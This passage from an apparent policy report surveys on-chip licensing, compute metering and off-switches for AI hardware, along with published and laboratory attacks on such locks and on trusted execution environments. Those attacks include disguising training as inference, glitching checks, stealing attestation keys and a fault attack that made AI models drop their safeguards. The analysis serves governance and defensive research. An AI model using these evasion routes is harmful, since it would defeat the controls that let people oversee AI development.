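A counter of this kind suits a limit on inference better. In *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the license for a deployed AI system carries a compute budget and an expiry date. An authority signs the license in a slow online process, and a circuit on the chip then meters each use offline and enforces a hard cap. This cap is meant to cover everything the chip does, but the hardware is only a sketch attached to a formal model.

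To limit a training run, the authorizer has to know which chips are working on it and add up their use, or else the chips have to recognize the job. The simplest way to find out which chips are involved is to ask the owner. In the earlier example of a declared run on 1,000 chips, the authorizer could license each chip for the six days the run needs. But nothing ties an ordinary license to the declared job, and the owner can add chips that were licensed for something else. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a developer that reports using 80% of its data center for inference and 20% for training when the entire site is training one model. The developer could also describe the stages of one large run as several unrelated runs. A cloud provider might notice that training was reported as inference from the way the chips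 are networked, but a developer with its own data center has no outside provider to notice this.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a way to check an owner's claims without new hardware. Software inside a trusted execution environment would keep a signed record of the code and data used on the chips, and the authorizer would renew licenses only for owners whose records showed they had followed the rules. In 2025 two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing such software. Nvidia's trusted execution environment covered only a single server at the time, and Ansari still listed support for work spread across several chips as missing in April 2026. The authorizer could also respond only after the work was done, so a developer willing to break the rules once could finish a short run before its licenses expired.

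Another option is to meter something more specific than time. O'Gara and colleagues, adapting a list from RAND, consider these quantities:

- Floating-point operations, which indicate high-precision matrix multiplication, and integer operations, which indicate the faster, less precise kind.
- Traffic between a chip and its memory, which carries the model's internal numbers and batches of data.
- Traffic between chips, which occurs in both training and inference when a job uses many chips.
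- Energy and clock cycles, which show only how hard the chip is working.

None of these occurs only in training. A meter that counted only floating-point operations would also miss work moved to integer arithmetic, the same loophole that MIRI's draft treaty closes with its rule on less precise numbers. Several meters together might distinguish jobs better, but O'Gara and colleagues leave which quantities to measure as an open research question.

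A designer could also restrict which chips can work together. In one version, which RAND calls a "fixed set", a chip exchanges data at full speed only with a group of chips approved in advance. Ansari describes a proposal to keep traffic with chips outside the group below 1 gigabyte a second, compared with about 900 gigabytes a second on the H100's fast links. This slows a run but doesn't limit its total FLOP, so at the assumed computing speed, a group of 32 chips could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year. Ansari rates such restrictions as speculative, partly because nobody has worked out what bandwidth would block large training runs while still allowing other scientific computing.

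### A guarded processor beside the chip

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) addresses this gap by tracking data as it moves between chips. It is the design described earlier, with a sealed chip and a supervising processor, called the "guarantee processor". In the arrangement that Petrie and Aarne favor, called an interlock, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. The processor can then detect which chips are exchanging data and hold back data that would break a rule.

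Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card is the most promising place for a third party to build this processor. Network cards already handle traffic between servers, and data centers can replace them without replacing the AI chips. Amazon, for instance, fits its own cards to servers containing Nvidia chips. The modified card would supervise a whole server or a small group of servers as one unit.

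The interlock would also encrypt the data it passes on, so that only approved chips could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic between the chip and the rest of the server would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power, encrypting the fast links between neighboring chips about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to the chip's main memory about 11%. A guarantee processor near the edge of the system would therefore use less computing power, but it would have access to less of the traffic. Ansari notes that the published work has not addressed the effect on performance of passing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor.

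The enclosure keeps the owner away from both processors. If the authorities only want reliable records, the enclosure needs to be tamper-evident. If they want to restrict future use, it must disable the chip before an intruder can reach the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest a sensing mesh in the enclosure wall, with a battery to keep it working when the power is off. A break in the mesh could trigger a damaging surge of voltage or set off a small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy circuits. The enclosure must also let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, which is difficult without leaving openings.

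#### Licenses for a device or for one run

A FlexHEG device can require a license for all use, for certain kinds of work such as training above a threshold, or for one named run. For a named run, the authorizer signs an approval, and the device blocks the run without it. Petrie and colleagues add that the device could require signatures from all or a majority of a set of governments. The device would then enforce the signatures that MIRI's draft requires from American and Chinese inspectors. Ansari calls this kind of shared control speculative, and one unsolved question is what happens when a signatory does not respond.

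A device could also enforce a compute limit without any license, by blocking any operation that would take a run over the limit. To do this, it needs a running total of all the work behind the data it is handling, including work done on other chips.

#### Counting each operation once

Chips in a training run constantly pass results back and forth, so adding up their work can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B does another 1,000 and returns its result with a note that 3,000 operations went into it. If A added that number to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations, although only 3,000 took place.

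Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each guarantee processor keep a list with a separate entry for each chip:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on to clear any leftover data. Each guarantee processor then gives its chip a new session number and a count of zero.
2. The processor increases its own chip's count as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data, the processor attaches its whole list.
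4. When data arrives, the receiving processor compares the attached list with its own. It adds any new chips and keeps the higher of the two counts for each chip already listed.

In the example, chip A's final list is "A: 2,000; B: 1,000", which gives the correct total. The list takes little storage. Each entry is 28 bytes, so a list covering a million chips takes about 30 megabytes. The processor still needs a reliable count of its own chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking that count from the chip's performance counters, its code or its power use, so the processor again depends partly on the chip it supervises.

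The method counts all the work that could have influenced a piece of data, whether or not it did. At the assumed speed, 1,000 connected chips running inference would reach a count of 10^24 in about 12 days, even if they trained nothing. Their operator would have to restart the chips before then and reload the model, or the authorities would have to exempt inference and find a way to recognize it.

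A developer could also evade the limit by training a model up to it, saving the model, restarting the chips and loading the saved model as though it were ordinary data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor inspect incoming data and certify a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data does, or that the system accept data only after a long delay. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer trying to reach 10^27 FLOP by restarting would spend more than two years waiting. The system could admit small amounts of unexplained data immediately, as long as it kept a running total.

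To protect a developer's secrets, the processors can combine their lists into a signed statement that training a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure or how the developer trained it. More detailed rules are harder to check. To show which training methods it used, a developer might declare every operation, and the guarantee processors would recompute a random sample. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips would produce about a gigabyte of these declarations every second, too much for each device to store. They describe automated checking of such records as a research project.

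#### Work that needs no license

The baseline ruleset described earlier would let a device without a license do a limited range of work. The device could run in a small cluster if it confirmed that little data can leave the cluster, since otherwise an owner could join many small clusters into a large one. It could also run particular jobs that authorities had signed in advance, such as a popular AI model with its safeguards or a common scientific simulation. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips used for inference might then run without a license, and only developers would need to apply for one.

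This would confine the licensing burden to the people a compute limit is meant to restrict, but it would also weaken the off-switch. The authorizer could not stop approved models from running, even by withholding every license, and could not withdraw its approval if one later proved dangerous.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the scheme, proposed rules that chips would check entirely on their own, with no central registry and no human inspections. By April 2025 Petrie and colleagues had concluded that early versions probably could not achieve this, because some safety rules are too vague for a chip to check and nobody could reasonably trust an untested lock to be flawless. They expected early devices to need occasional inspections, and therefore a registry of owners and locations.

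### Security blocks throughout the chip

A guarantee processor or a firmware check gives an attacker a single target. Petrie therefore proposed in 2025 to build thousands of small locks, which he calls security blocks, into the chip itself, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them. Each block contains a random number generator, a circuit for checking signatures, a counter, and a small piece of logic that the chip needs in order to work.

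When a block needs permission, it generates a random nonce, and the chip's owner passes the nonce to the authorizer. The authorizer returns a license signed for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit, then adds the licensed amount to its usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its piece of essential logic.

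That piece of logic can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends data left if the first digit of the data's address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the switch stops, data doesn't reach the right place and the chip's results are wrong. Other blocks could control the circuits that add numbers. Designers could put blocks wherever they would least disturb the rest of the chip, as long as every route through the chip passed several of them.

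Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors. The signature-checking circuit accounts for most of them, with about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator needs as few as 70 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie warns that the blocks could still complicate the chip's physical layout, and that a flaw in them could stop lawful work.

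The bigger burden may fall on the authorizer. Petrie considers a case with 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, every block receiving two licenses a day. The authorizer would have to sign two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 every second. Over five years that makes about 3.65 × 10^12 licenses. Each nonce has 128 binary digits, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is still only about 1 in 10^26. (Petrie's own figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic slip, which makes no practical difference.)

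The zero starting allowance also means that a chip with a security block stays off if it restarts while the authorizer is unreachable. Under the firmware design, a chip can keep spare licenses in memory and use one after a restart, but a security block generates a new nonce each time, so an owner cannot stockpile licenses. Sending the nonces out takes only about 10 kilobytes of data, but operators who keep a data center disconnected from outside networks for security may object to any regular outgoing message.

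#### Variants that rely on different assumptions

Petrie wants several kinds of block on each chip, so that a weakness in one kind would not unlock the rest. He sketches three alternatives to the main design:

- **Without random numbers.** It is hard to verify that a random number generator is really random. A block could instead combine its identity number with a count of the licenses it has used. It would record each license in an antifuse, a tiny connection that a high voltage closes permanently. Daily licenses over five years would need about 2,000 antifuses. The high voltage would come from outside the block, and an attacker might be able to cut it off.
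- **Without public-key cryptography.** A future quantum computer might forge signatures of the common kind. In this variant the block and the authorizer share a secret 256-bit key and use AES, a standard encryption method. Tens of thousands of these blocks would fit on less than 1% of a modern chip. The chip would then hold secrets that an attacker could try to extract, so each block should have a different key.
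- **Without any cryptography.** The block stores 10,000 secret bits, and the authorizer has a copy. For each license the block asks for a random selection of 50 bits. About 100 licenses over five years would reveal at most half the bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would still have to guess about 25 bits of each new license, which is 33 million possibilities. If the block allowed one try a second, testing them all would take about a year.

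Each of these blocks counts the operations passing through it but, like the firmware meter, has no information about the job they belong to. Petrie suggests that later versions might accept licenses for a particular model or an approved workload, but he gives no design for this. His blocks would therefore make a strong off-switch for a chip, while the FlexHEG design covers how to limit a run in much more detail.

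### How near the designs are to working chips

Two independent reviews rate these designs low on readiness. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025), a MIRI paper, rates hardware-enabled controls "Low", the bottom of three grades, which means that the technology lacks even functional prototypes and researchers have yet to define important aspects of it. The paper rates data-center-level controls "High", which means that no technological hurdles stand in the way. Where inspectors can enter the data center, an authorizer therefore has little reason to wait for on-chip controls.

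In April 2026, Ansari judged that hardware-enforced licensing, like on-chip meters and off-switches, still "requires R&D". This is the third of four levels on Ansari's scale, below "currently deployable" and "near-term", and covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari rated licensing that builds on the attestation features of existing chips as "near-term", provided it did not have to withstand a government with physical access. The ratings rest on published work, so they would miss anything a chip company had built in secret.

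The designers' own estimates of development time vary with the amount of new hardware:

| Design | New hardware | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | None | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version |
| CNAS security module | An improved module on new chips | 18 months to 4 years of development |
| Guarantee processor added to existing machines | Network card and enclosure | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward |
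| Guarantee processor built into new chips | New chip designs | 3.7 to 7.9 years until the new chips displace older ones in frontier AI development |
| Security blocks | New chip designs | Years, with no figure |

The firmware estimate dates from 2024, and more than two years later no AI chip in general use is known to have such a lock. Petrie's figure was rough because the details of the chips' architecture are secret. His schedule also assumed help from a manufacturer, because only the manufacturer can sign new firmware. The delay is therefore stronger evidence of a lack of customers or legal requirements for the lock than of engineering difficulty.

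For the longest estimate in the table, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation of chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI, based on sales trends from the research institute Epoch AI. If manufacturers began in December 2026, they would finish between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. The estimate that Ansari cites runs from mid-2032 to the end of 2034. Petrie and colleagues hope that AI programming tools will make it cheaper to keep the checking software current. Such tools would do less to speed up factories or the replacement of expensive chips. Meanwhile, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, manufacturers keep adding to the stock of chips without locks.

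Petrie and Aarne think that outsiders could develop a working FlexHEG system for $10 million to $100 million. This is cheap compared with a large data center, but data center operators or chip makers would still have to install the result. Their estimates for the system's four main projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years of work. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* expressed the hope of demonstrating convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which measures a chip's power use in fine detail. It could help a guarantee processor recognize what a chip is doing, but it does not stop the chip.

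Researchers made some progress on individual parts in 2026. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed throttles that slow a chip by restricting its memory system and tested them in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-center chip. Cutting certain memory resources to an eighth of normal reduced performance by as much as 80%. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. The added circuits were tiny, with fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage cells.

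Shrinking a shared memory cache greatly slowed a model while it processed a prompt, but hardly affected it while it generated an answer. Slowing the same cache produced the reverse pattern. A regulator could therefore slow some kinds of work more than others, which neither the firmware lock nor the security blocks can do. But an 80% cut leaves a fifth of the chip's speed, far more than RAND's 1%, so 5,000 throttled chips would be as fast as 1,000 normal ones. Ma and Forzani measured inference, so the results for training could differ. They also assumed that nobody could alter the chip's circuits, and left the question of when to trigger the throttle to others.

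*WADJET* (November 2026) presents a system for authorizing whole jobs and reports experiments with it on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rearrange after manufacture. FPGAs are useful for testing a design before paying to manufacture it, but large AI developers train their models on thousands of specialized chips. To enforce a limit on one large run, an authorizer would still need to link approvals across all of those chips.

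## Attempts to break hardware locks, in analysis and in the laboratory

No researcher appears to have published an attack on a license lock for AI chips, mainly because no such lock exists. O'Gara and colleagues called research on these locks "nascent" in 2025. The most similar design is *LLA* (2025), which puts a secret key in an AI chip and scrambles a model so that it works properly only with the right key. This would protect the model from thieves, but they could still train their own models, so it would not limit compute.

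The evidence is therefore indirect. Engineers have worked out on paper how someone might defeat the published designs, and researchers have attacked security features in processors already on sale, including some features that those designs would rely on.

### Who would attack, and how far one success would carry

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers, because a lock that stops a company may not stop a state. The lowest tier is a company that wants to avoid fees or reporting. It would mostly look for mistakes in the lock's software, such as a weak check at start-up or a flaw in how the chip reads licenses, or it would disguise training as other work. Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as signed firmware and secure boot, can in principle deal with these attacks. But once somebody finds a software flaw, the same attack works on every chip with that firmware until the manufacturer fixes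 the flaw and owners install the fix.

A company also has to keep its cheating secret. Petrie and Aarne expect the company to involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it. They cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed. The example is not entirely reassuring, since so many people went along with the fraud.

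Petrie designed his lock mainly against a richer attacker, a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, about three times the price of an H100 in 2025. This attacker belongs in Ansari's middle tier and could buy commercial equipment that infers secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or that causes a glitch, a brief electrical disturbance that makes a check go wrong. Ansari expects such groups to attack selected chips, because attacking thousands would be an industrial operation.

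The 10,000-chip figure is too loose for a strict compute limit. A lock could meet Petrie's goal and still let a group with 1,000 unlocked chips exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty within 12 days.

A state, the top tier of attacker, can open chips in a specialized laboratory and edit their circuits with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips, even for a state. Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They describe a state that openly breaks a treaty, assigns thousands of experts to the problem and sets up a routine process for disabling the locks. Whether that would work depends on how often the modifications succeed, how long each one takes and how many machines the state has. Petrie and Aarne say that the cost per chip is hard to estimate, so there is little data to support either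 view.

Ansari regards sabotage in design or manufacturing as the more serious threat from a state. A weakness hidden at that stage would be present in a whole production run, so the state would not need to work on the chips one by one.

### Thousands of locks instead of one

Petrie argues that an attacker who defeats one of his security blocks gains nothing while the others still corrupt the chip's results. He says this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where one successful attack is enough.

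Suppose that editing one circuit takes ten minutes, a figure chosen only for illustration. One machine could unlock 10,000 chips in 69 days if each chip had a single lock, but only one chip in that time if each had 10,000 separately locked blocks. If each edit succeeded 99.9% of the time and a failed edit ruined the chip, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive all 10,000 edits.

Petrie would make the edits harder by placing each block's security circuits right beside the logic they control, so that a slip would damage both. He adds that the smallest features on advanced chips are finer than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. Each block would run its checks at random times to stop one glitch from affecting many blocks at once. These defenses may weaken over time because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the tools for imaging and editing chips are getting cheaper and more accessible.

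All of this assumes that the attacker has to defeat the blocks separately. A flaw in a circuit that every block shares would remove that protection, however many blocks there were. Commercial processors have had flaws of this kind. In February 2025, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD processors used an insecure method to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, so an attacker could load malicious microcode.

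Mixing several kinds of block, as Petrie proposes, therefore seems essential to the design, though he presents the other kinds as additions. Mixing them also makes the design larger and harder to audit. Because the blocks are permanent circuits, a manufacturer could not fix a shared flaw with an update, as it could with a firmware lock.

An attacker might also find a route through the chip that no block guards, and rewrite a training program to use only that route. The rewritten program would work on every chip of the same design. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that every route passes through several blocks. The auditor would need the full design, which chip makers generally keep secret.

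Sabotage at the factory could disable any type of block. Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design. If the sabotage affected the whole production run, every chip in the sample would contain it, but the examiners would still have to recognize it. O'Gara and colleagues note that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for attackers to find a security circuit and for inspectors to find a hidden circuit.

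A treaty would make this problem worse if the states it restricts help to design the lock. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state might steer the designers toward an enclosure that a particular laser attack can defeat. The state could also hide a trigger that shuts down rivals' chips or causes small errors in their work.

Ansari also thinks the blocks have little room for protection against glitches or leaks, which takes up considerable space and power in smart cards and payment terminals. Signature checking leaves only about 4,000 of each block's 40,000 transistors for any such protection and everything else.

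The doubt about leaks matters mostly for the block variants that hold secret keys, because the main type stores no secret that an eavesdropper could steal. There is also room for larger blocks, since 10,000 blocks of three times the size would take up 1.5% of an H100 instead of 0.5%. Glitches are the harder problem, because they could affect every type of block, and nobody has built a block to test.

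### Checking two of the calculations

An attacker could reuse a license if a new nonce matched an old one, but the chance of that is about 1 in 10^26 per draw. If each of the billion blocks in Petrie's example drew a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of any match would still be about 1 in 600 million.

The calculation assumes that the nonces are truly random. Suppose a flaw left only 50 of the 128 bits unpredictable, in the same way on every block, and an attacker had collected every license ever issued under one signing key. A block drawing one nonce a second would then draw one that matched an old license about every five minutes. The security of this part therefore depends far more on the quality of the random number generator than on the length of the nonce, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

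In the second calculation, Petrie estimates that guessing a 50-bit license for the block that uses no cryptography would take about a year. The estimate assumes that 100 licenses have revealed half of the block's 10,000 secret bits, and that the attacker tries one combination of the missing bits every second.

But the block asks for a different random selection each time, and some selections happen to contain mostly bits that the attacker knows. An attacker who gets a new selection with each guess would succeed after about 20 days on average. Petrie's other assumption errs in the opposite direction. Random selections overlap, so 100 licenses would reveal about 39% of the bits, not half, and the average time rises to a little over two years. His estimate is therefore about right for 100 licenses, but the result changes enormously with the number of licenses:

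| Licenses the attacker has recorded | Share of the secret revealed | Average time to guess one license |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% | 8,500 years |
| 100 | 39% | 2.2 years |
| 150 | 53% | 8 days |
| 200 | 63% | 7 hours |

Petrie assumes that owners will not restart their chips often, because each restart requires a new license. An owner who reported frequent power failures could collect licenses much faster than planned, so the authorizer would have to limit the number it issued. The design is easy to strengthen. With 20,000 stored bits and 100 in each license, the average time to guess a license would be about 150 million years after 100 licenses had been issued, and still about 20 years after 200. Even in the weaker version, each successful guess would give an attacker only one license for one block.

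### Laboratory attacks on protected processors

An authorizer that renews licenses based on signed records from a trusted execution environment needs those records to be true. Researchers have broken these environments many times. Ansari lists Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe among the attacks on SGX, one of Intel's trusted execution environments.

The attack most relevant to AI chips was disclosed in October 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes a homemade device that records the encrypted data passing between a server's processor and its memory. Because the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, the recordings contained patterns from which the researchers recovered the secret key that an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine. Intel's own checks rated the machine as fully up to date. The device cost less than $1,000 in secondhand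 parts, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. The researchers also extracted keys from software running in the protected environment of a recent AMD server processor.

Chuang and colleagues defeated Nvidia's protection without breaking into an Nvidia chip. An AI chip relies on the server's main processor to confirm that the machine around it can be trusted. Using the stolen key, they passed Nvidia's checks while their workloads ran unprotected. They could also present a report from an AI chip in a different computer as their own.

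A data center owner who stole a signing key could send an authorizer false records and get licenses for forbidden work. The attack would not make a chip run without a license, so it threatens schemes that grant licenses based on owners' records more than it threatens a plain off-switch. It is also an exception to Ansari's view that physical attacks do not scale, because one stolen key can sign any number of false reports until the authorizer stops accepting it.

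SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company still considers such physical attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in its current processors. Newer hardware does not necessarily solve the problem. SecurityWeek notes that two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older generation of memory, and the TEE.fail attack extended the method to the current one.

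The manufacturers' position makes sense for their usual customers, who rent computers from a cloud provider and trust it to guard the building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a trend toward environments that run with very little slowdown, even if they resist physical attack less well. Under a compute limit, however, the building's operator may be the party the authorizer suspects. Research on checking AI workloads often makes the same assumption as the manufacturers. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about how a large model was trained or run, treats Nvidia's hardware as trusted and leaves physical attacks out of scope.

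Nvidia has closed some gaps in its newer chips. The H100 leaves its memory and its fast links to other chips unencrypted, while the B100 generation that followed encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that still needs two signed reports, one from the server's processor and one from the AI chip, so a forged processor report would remain a danger. Outsiders also have trouble looking for other weaknesses because Nvidia's system is proprietary and highly complex, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026).

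Two attacks published in 2026 targeted Nvidia hardware directly, though neither involved a license lock. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes software that gained full control of a host computer by disturbing the memory of a consumer graphics card. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used physical access but no software privileges. It caused errors in two small Nvidia modules for robots and similar devices, which made AI models drop their safeguards. A setup costing under $1,000 also caused errors in one of the modules.

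All these results come from a few machines in laboratories. They are good evidence that a first success can be cheap, but little evidence of the cost of unlocking the ten-thousandth chip, except where the attacker obtains a reusable key. In 2024, CNAS proposed that the US government offer a public prize for finding flaws in the security of existing AI chips. Such a prize could produce better evidence, especially if it required contestants to repeat an attack on many chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest testing some protections on FPGAs if chip makers will not cooperate.

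### When it is enough for tampering to leave traces

O'Gara and colleagues define two standards of protection besides tamper resistance and tamper evidence. A tamper-proof device is one that no relevant attacker can afford to break, and a tamper-respondent device reacts to an attack, for example by erasing its keys.

Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody looks for it and the owner fears being caught. CNAS thinks it could be sufficient where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware, which is usually possible with a company under domestic law. It could also work against states that want to cheat in secret while staying in a treaty.

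Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If an operator had altered 1,000 chips out of 100,000, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the operator had altered only 100, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000. These figures assume that inspectors always recognize tampering, which may be optimistic. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some seals from the Cold War, but they think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data center's chips without detection, particularly if inspectors combined seals with cameras.

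The bigger weakness is that inspections may come too late. The 1,000 altered chips could finish a forbidden run in 12 days, so even monthly inspections might find the tampering only after the operator had trained the model and copied it elsewhere. Tamper evidence can therefore help deter and punish violations, which may be enough if the limit is meant as a general restraint on competition, but it is a poor safeguard if the limit is meant to prevent a single dangerous model.

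The seal also has to cover the right equipment. The device in *TEE.fail* was connected to the server's memory, so a seal around only the AI chip would have stayed intact. A chip sabotaged at the factory would also have an unbroken seal.

Inspectors cannot examine smuggled chips they cannot locate, and a government that has openly left an agreement no longer needs to hide its tampering. In these cases the lock has to hold, or the enclosure has to disable the chip when somebody opens it. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale in 2025 with the highest rating for physical security under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. O'Gara and colleagues add that much of the existing work concerns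 smart cards and other low-power chips, and that engineers have not tested the methods extensively on hot, fast AI chips.

An enclosure that destroys its chip also makes false alarms expensive. If each chip averaged one false alarm every 100 years, a data center with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year, worth roughly $30 million at 2025 prices. A false alarm from a tamper-evident seal would only require an inspector's visit.

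A lock may only delay a determined state. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that operators use AI chips for around three years and that upgrades come about every two, so attackers would have to start again with each generation if manufacturers had fixed the old flaws. A state that took three years to unlock its chips would then have outdated hardware. That would be a serious handicap in a race to build the most advanced model, but a smaller one in breaking a fixed limit on total FLOP, because old chips can still reach 10^24 if they run for longer.

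## Locks and remote shutdown in products already in use

Locks in products on the market have had to withstand paying customers, thieves and hobbyists as well as laboratory researchers, and they have also had to cope with their makers' own mistakes. None of these products limits AI training, so each case is only partly relevant to a compute limit. How relevant it is depends mostly on what the lock restricted, who controlled it and how badly somebody wanted to open it.

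### Throttles and paid features on processors

In 2021 Nvidia wanted its graphics cards to go to gamers rather than cryptocurrency miners. Miners used the cards to earn Ethereum, a digital currency, by repeating one kind of calculation very fast. Starting with the GeForce RTX 3060, Nvidia made its cards do that calculation at about half speed. The limiter combined changes to the chip, the card's start-up firmware and the driver (the program through which a computer operates the card), according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia had described a "secure handshake" between the three, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*.

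Nvidia itself then undid the lock in March 2021 by giving developers and Windows testers a new driver that lacked part of the throttling code. The driver let an RTX 3060 mine at full speed, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The company said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but other websites already had copies.

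Outsiders took longer to get around the limiter. NiceHash, which makes mining software, got limited cards back to 70% of full mining speed in August 2021 and, on all but two models, to 100% in May 2022 (TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*). In one test of the full unlock, an RTX 3080 Ti made 117 million guesses a second, up from 85 to 88 million. Until then, miners could use the whole card only by mining two currencies at once (PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*). The two remaining models had a revised limiter, and NiceHash recovered 90% of their speed within weeks (Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*). By October 2022 Ethereum no longer relied on mining, and Nvidia's own drivers had reportedly stopped applying the limiter (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly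 Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*).

Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest commercial example of a chip that slows one kind of job and leaves the rest alone, as a limit on training would need to do. Miners got around it by changing their software, and a developer could similarly mix training with other work until the chip no longer detected it. The slowdown was also mild. The earlier example of a forbidden run on 1,000 chips would take 23 days instead of 12 at half speed, and under 17 days at 70%. But the limiter had no signed, expiring license, so its defeat is little evidence of how long such a license would hold.

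The stray driver is more directly relevant because an AI chip that accepts any firmware its manufacturer has signed would also accept firmware signed by mistake. Rollback protection would prevent a return to the faulty version only after the owner had installed a newer one, so somebody would have to make owners install the correction.

RAND cited Intel On Demand as similar to its own licensing scheme, and Ansari repeats the description of it as commercially viable. Intel sold two generations of its Xeon server processors with certain special-purpose features switched off, including the trusted execution environment SGX. Customers could pay once to turn a feature on permanently, or pay according to use. Control lay with Intel and hardware suppliers such as HPE and Lenovo, which Intel lists as providers.

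The scheme seems to be over. Intel archived its supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The newer Xeon 6 processors don't have it (HotHardware, *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*). Customers complained that they were paying twice for circuits in processors they had already bought. Intel had dropped an earlier scheme, which sold unlock codes for a cheap desktop processor, after a similarly hostile reception (TechRadar).

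Intel's Xeon processors show that a large chip maker can build a license check and a usage meter into its products and ship them. But a Xeon without a license still did its ordinary work, while an AI chip without one would halt or run very slowly. Intel's customers also got extra features for the license fee. Buyers of a locked AI chip would get nothing they wanted, so if only one manufacturer added the lock, it would probably lose sales to the others, and a government would have to require it of all of them. The lack of any well-known break doesn't prove much about the strength of Intel's lock, since it is unclear whether many customers wanted the features.

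### Disabling machines from a distance

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. GPS units showed where the machines had gone, and the thieves could not turn on the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News. The Washington Times (2022) reports that the dealership shut them down.

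The well-known story rests on one unnamed contact in Melitopol, as DW made clear when it repeated the report. The contact also said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the machines would still be worth something as spare parts. Nobody reported how the bypass attempt ended.

It also isn't clear whether the dealership sent the harvesters a stop command or whether the harvesters needed a permission to run that never came. If it was a command, thieves who expected it could have blocked it. The expiring licenses proposed for AI chips are meant to remove this weakness. The thieves in Chechnya also had less reason to persist than smugglers of AI chips would, since 1,000 H100s cost about six times as much as the whole haul at 2025 prices.

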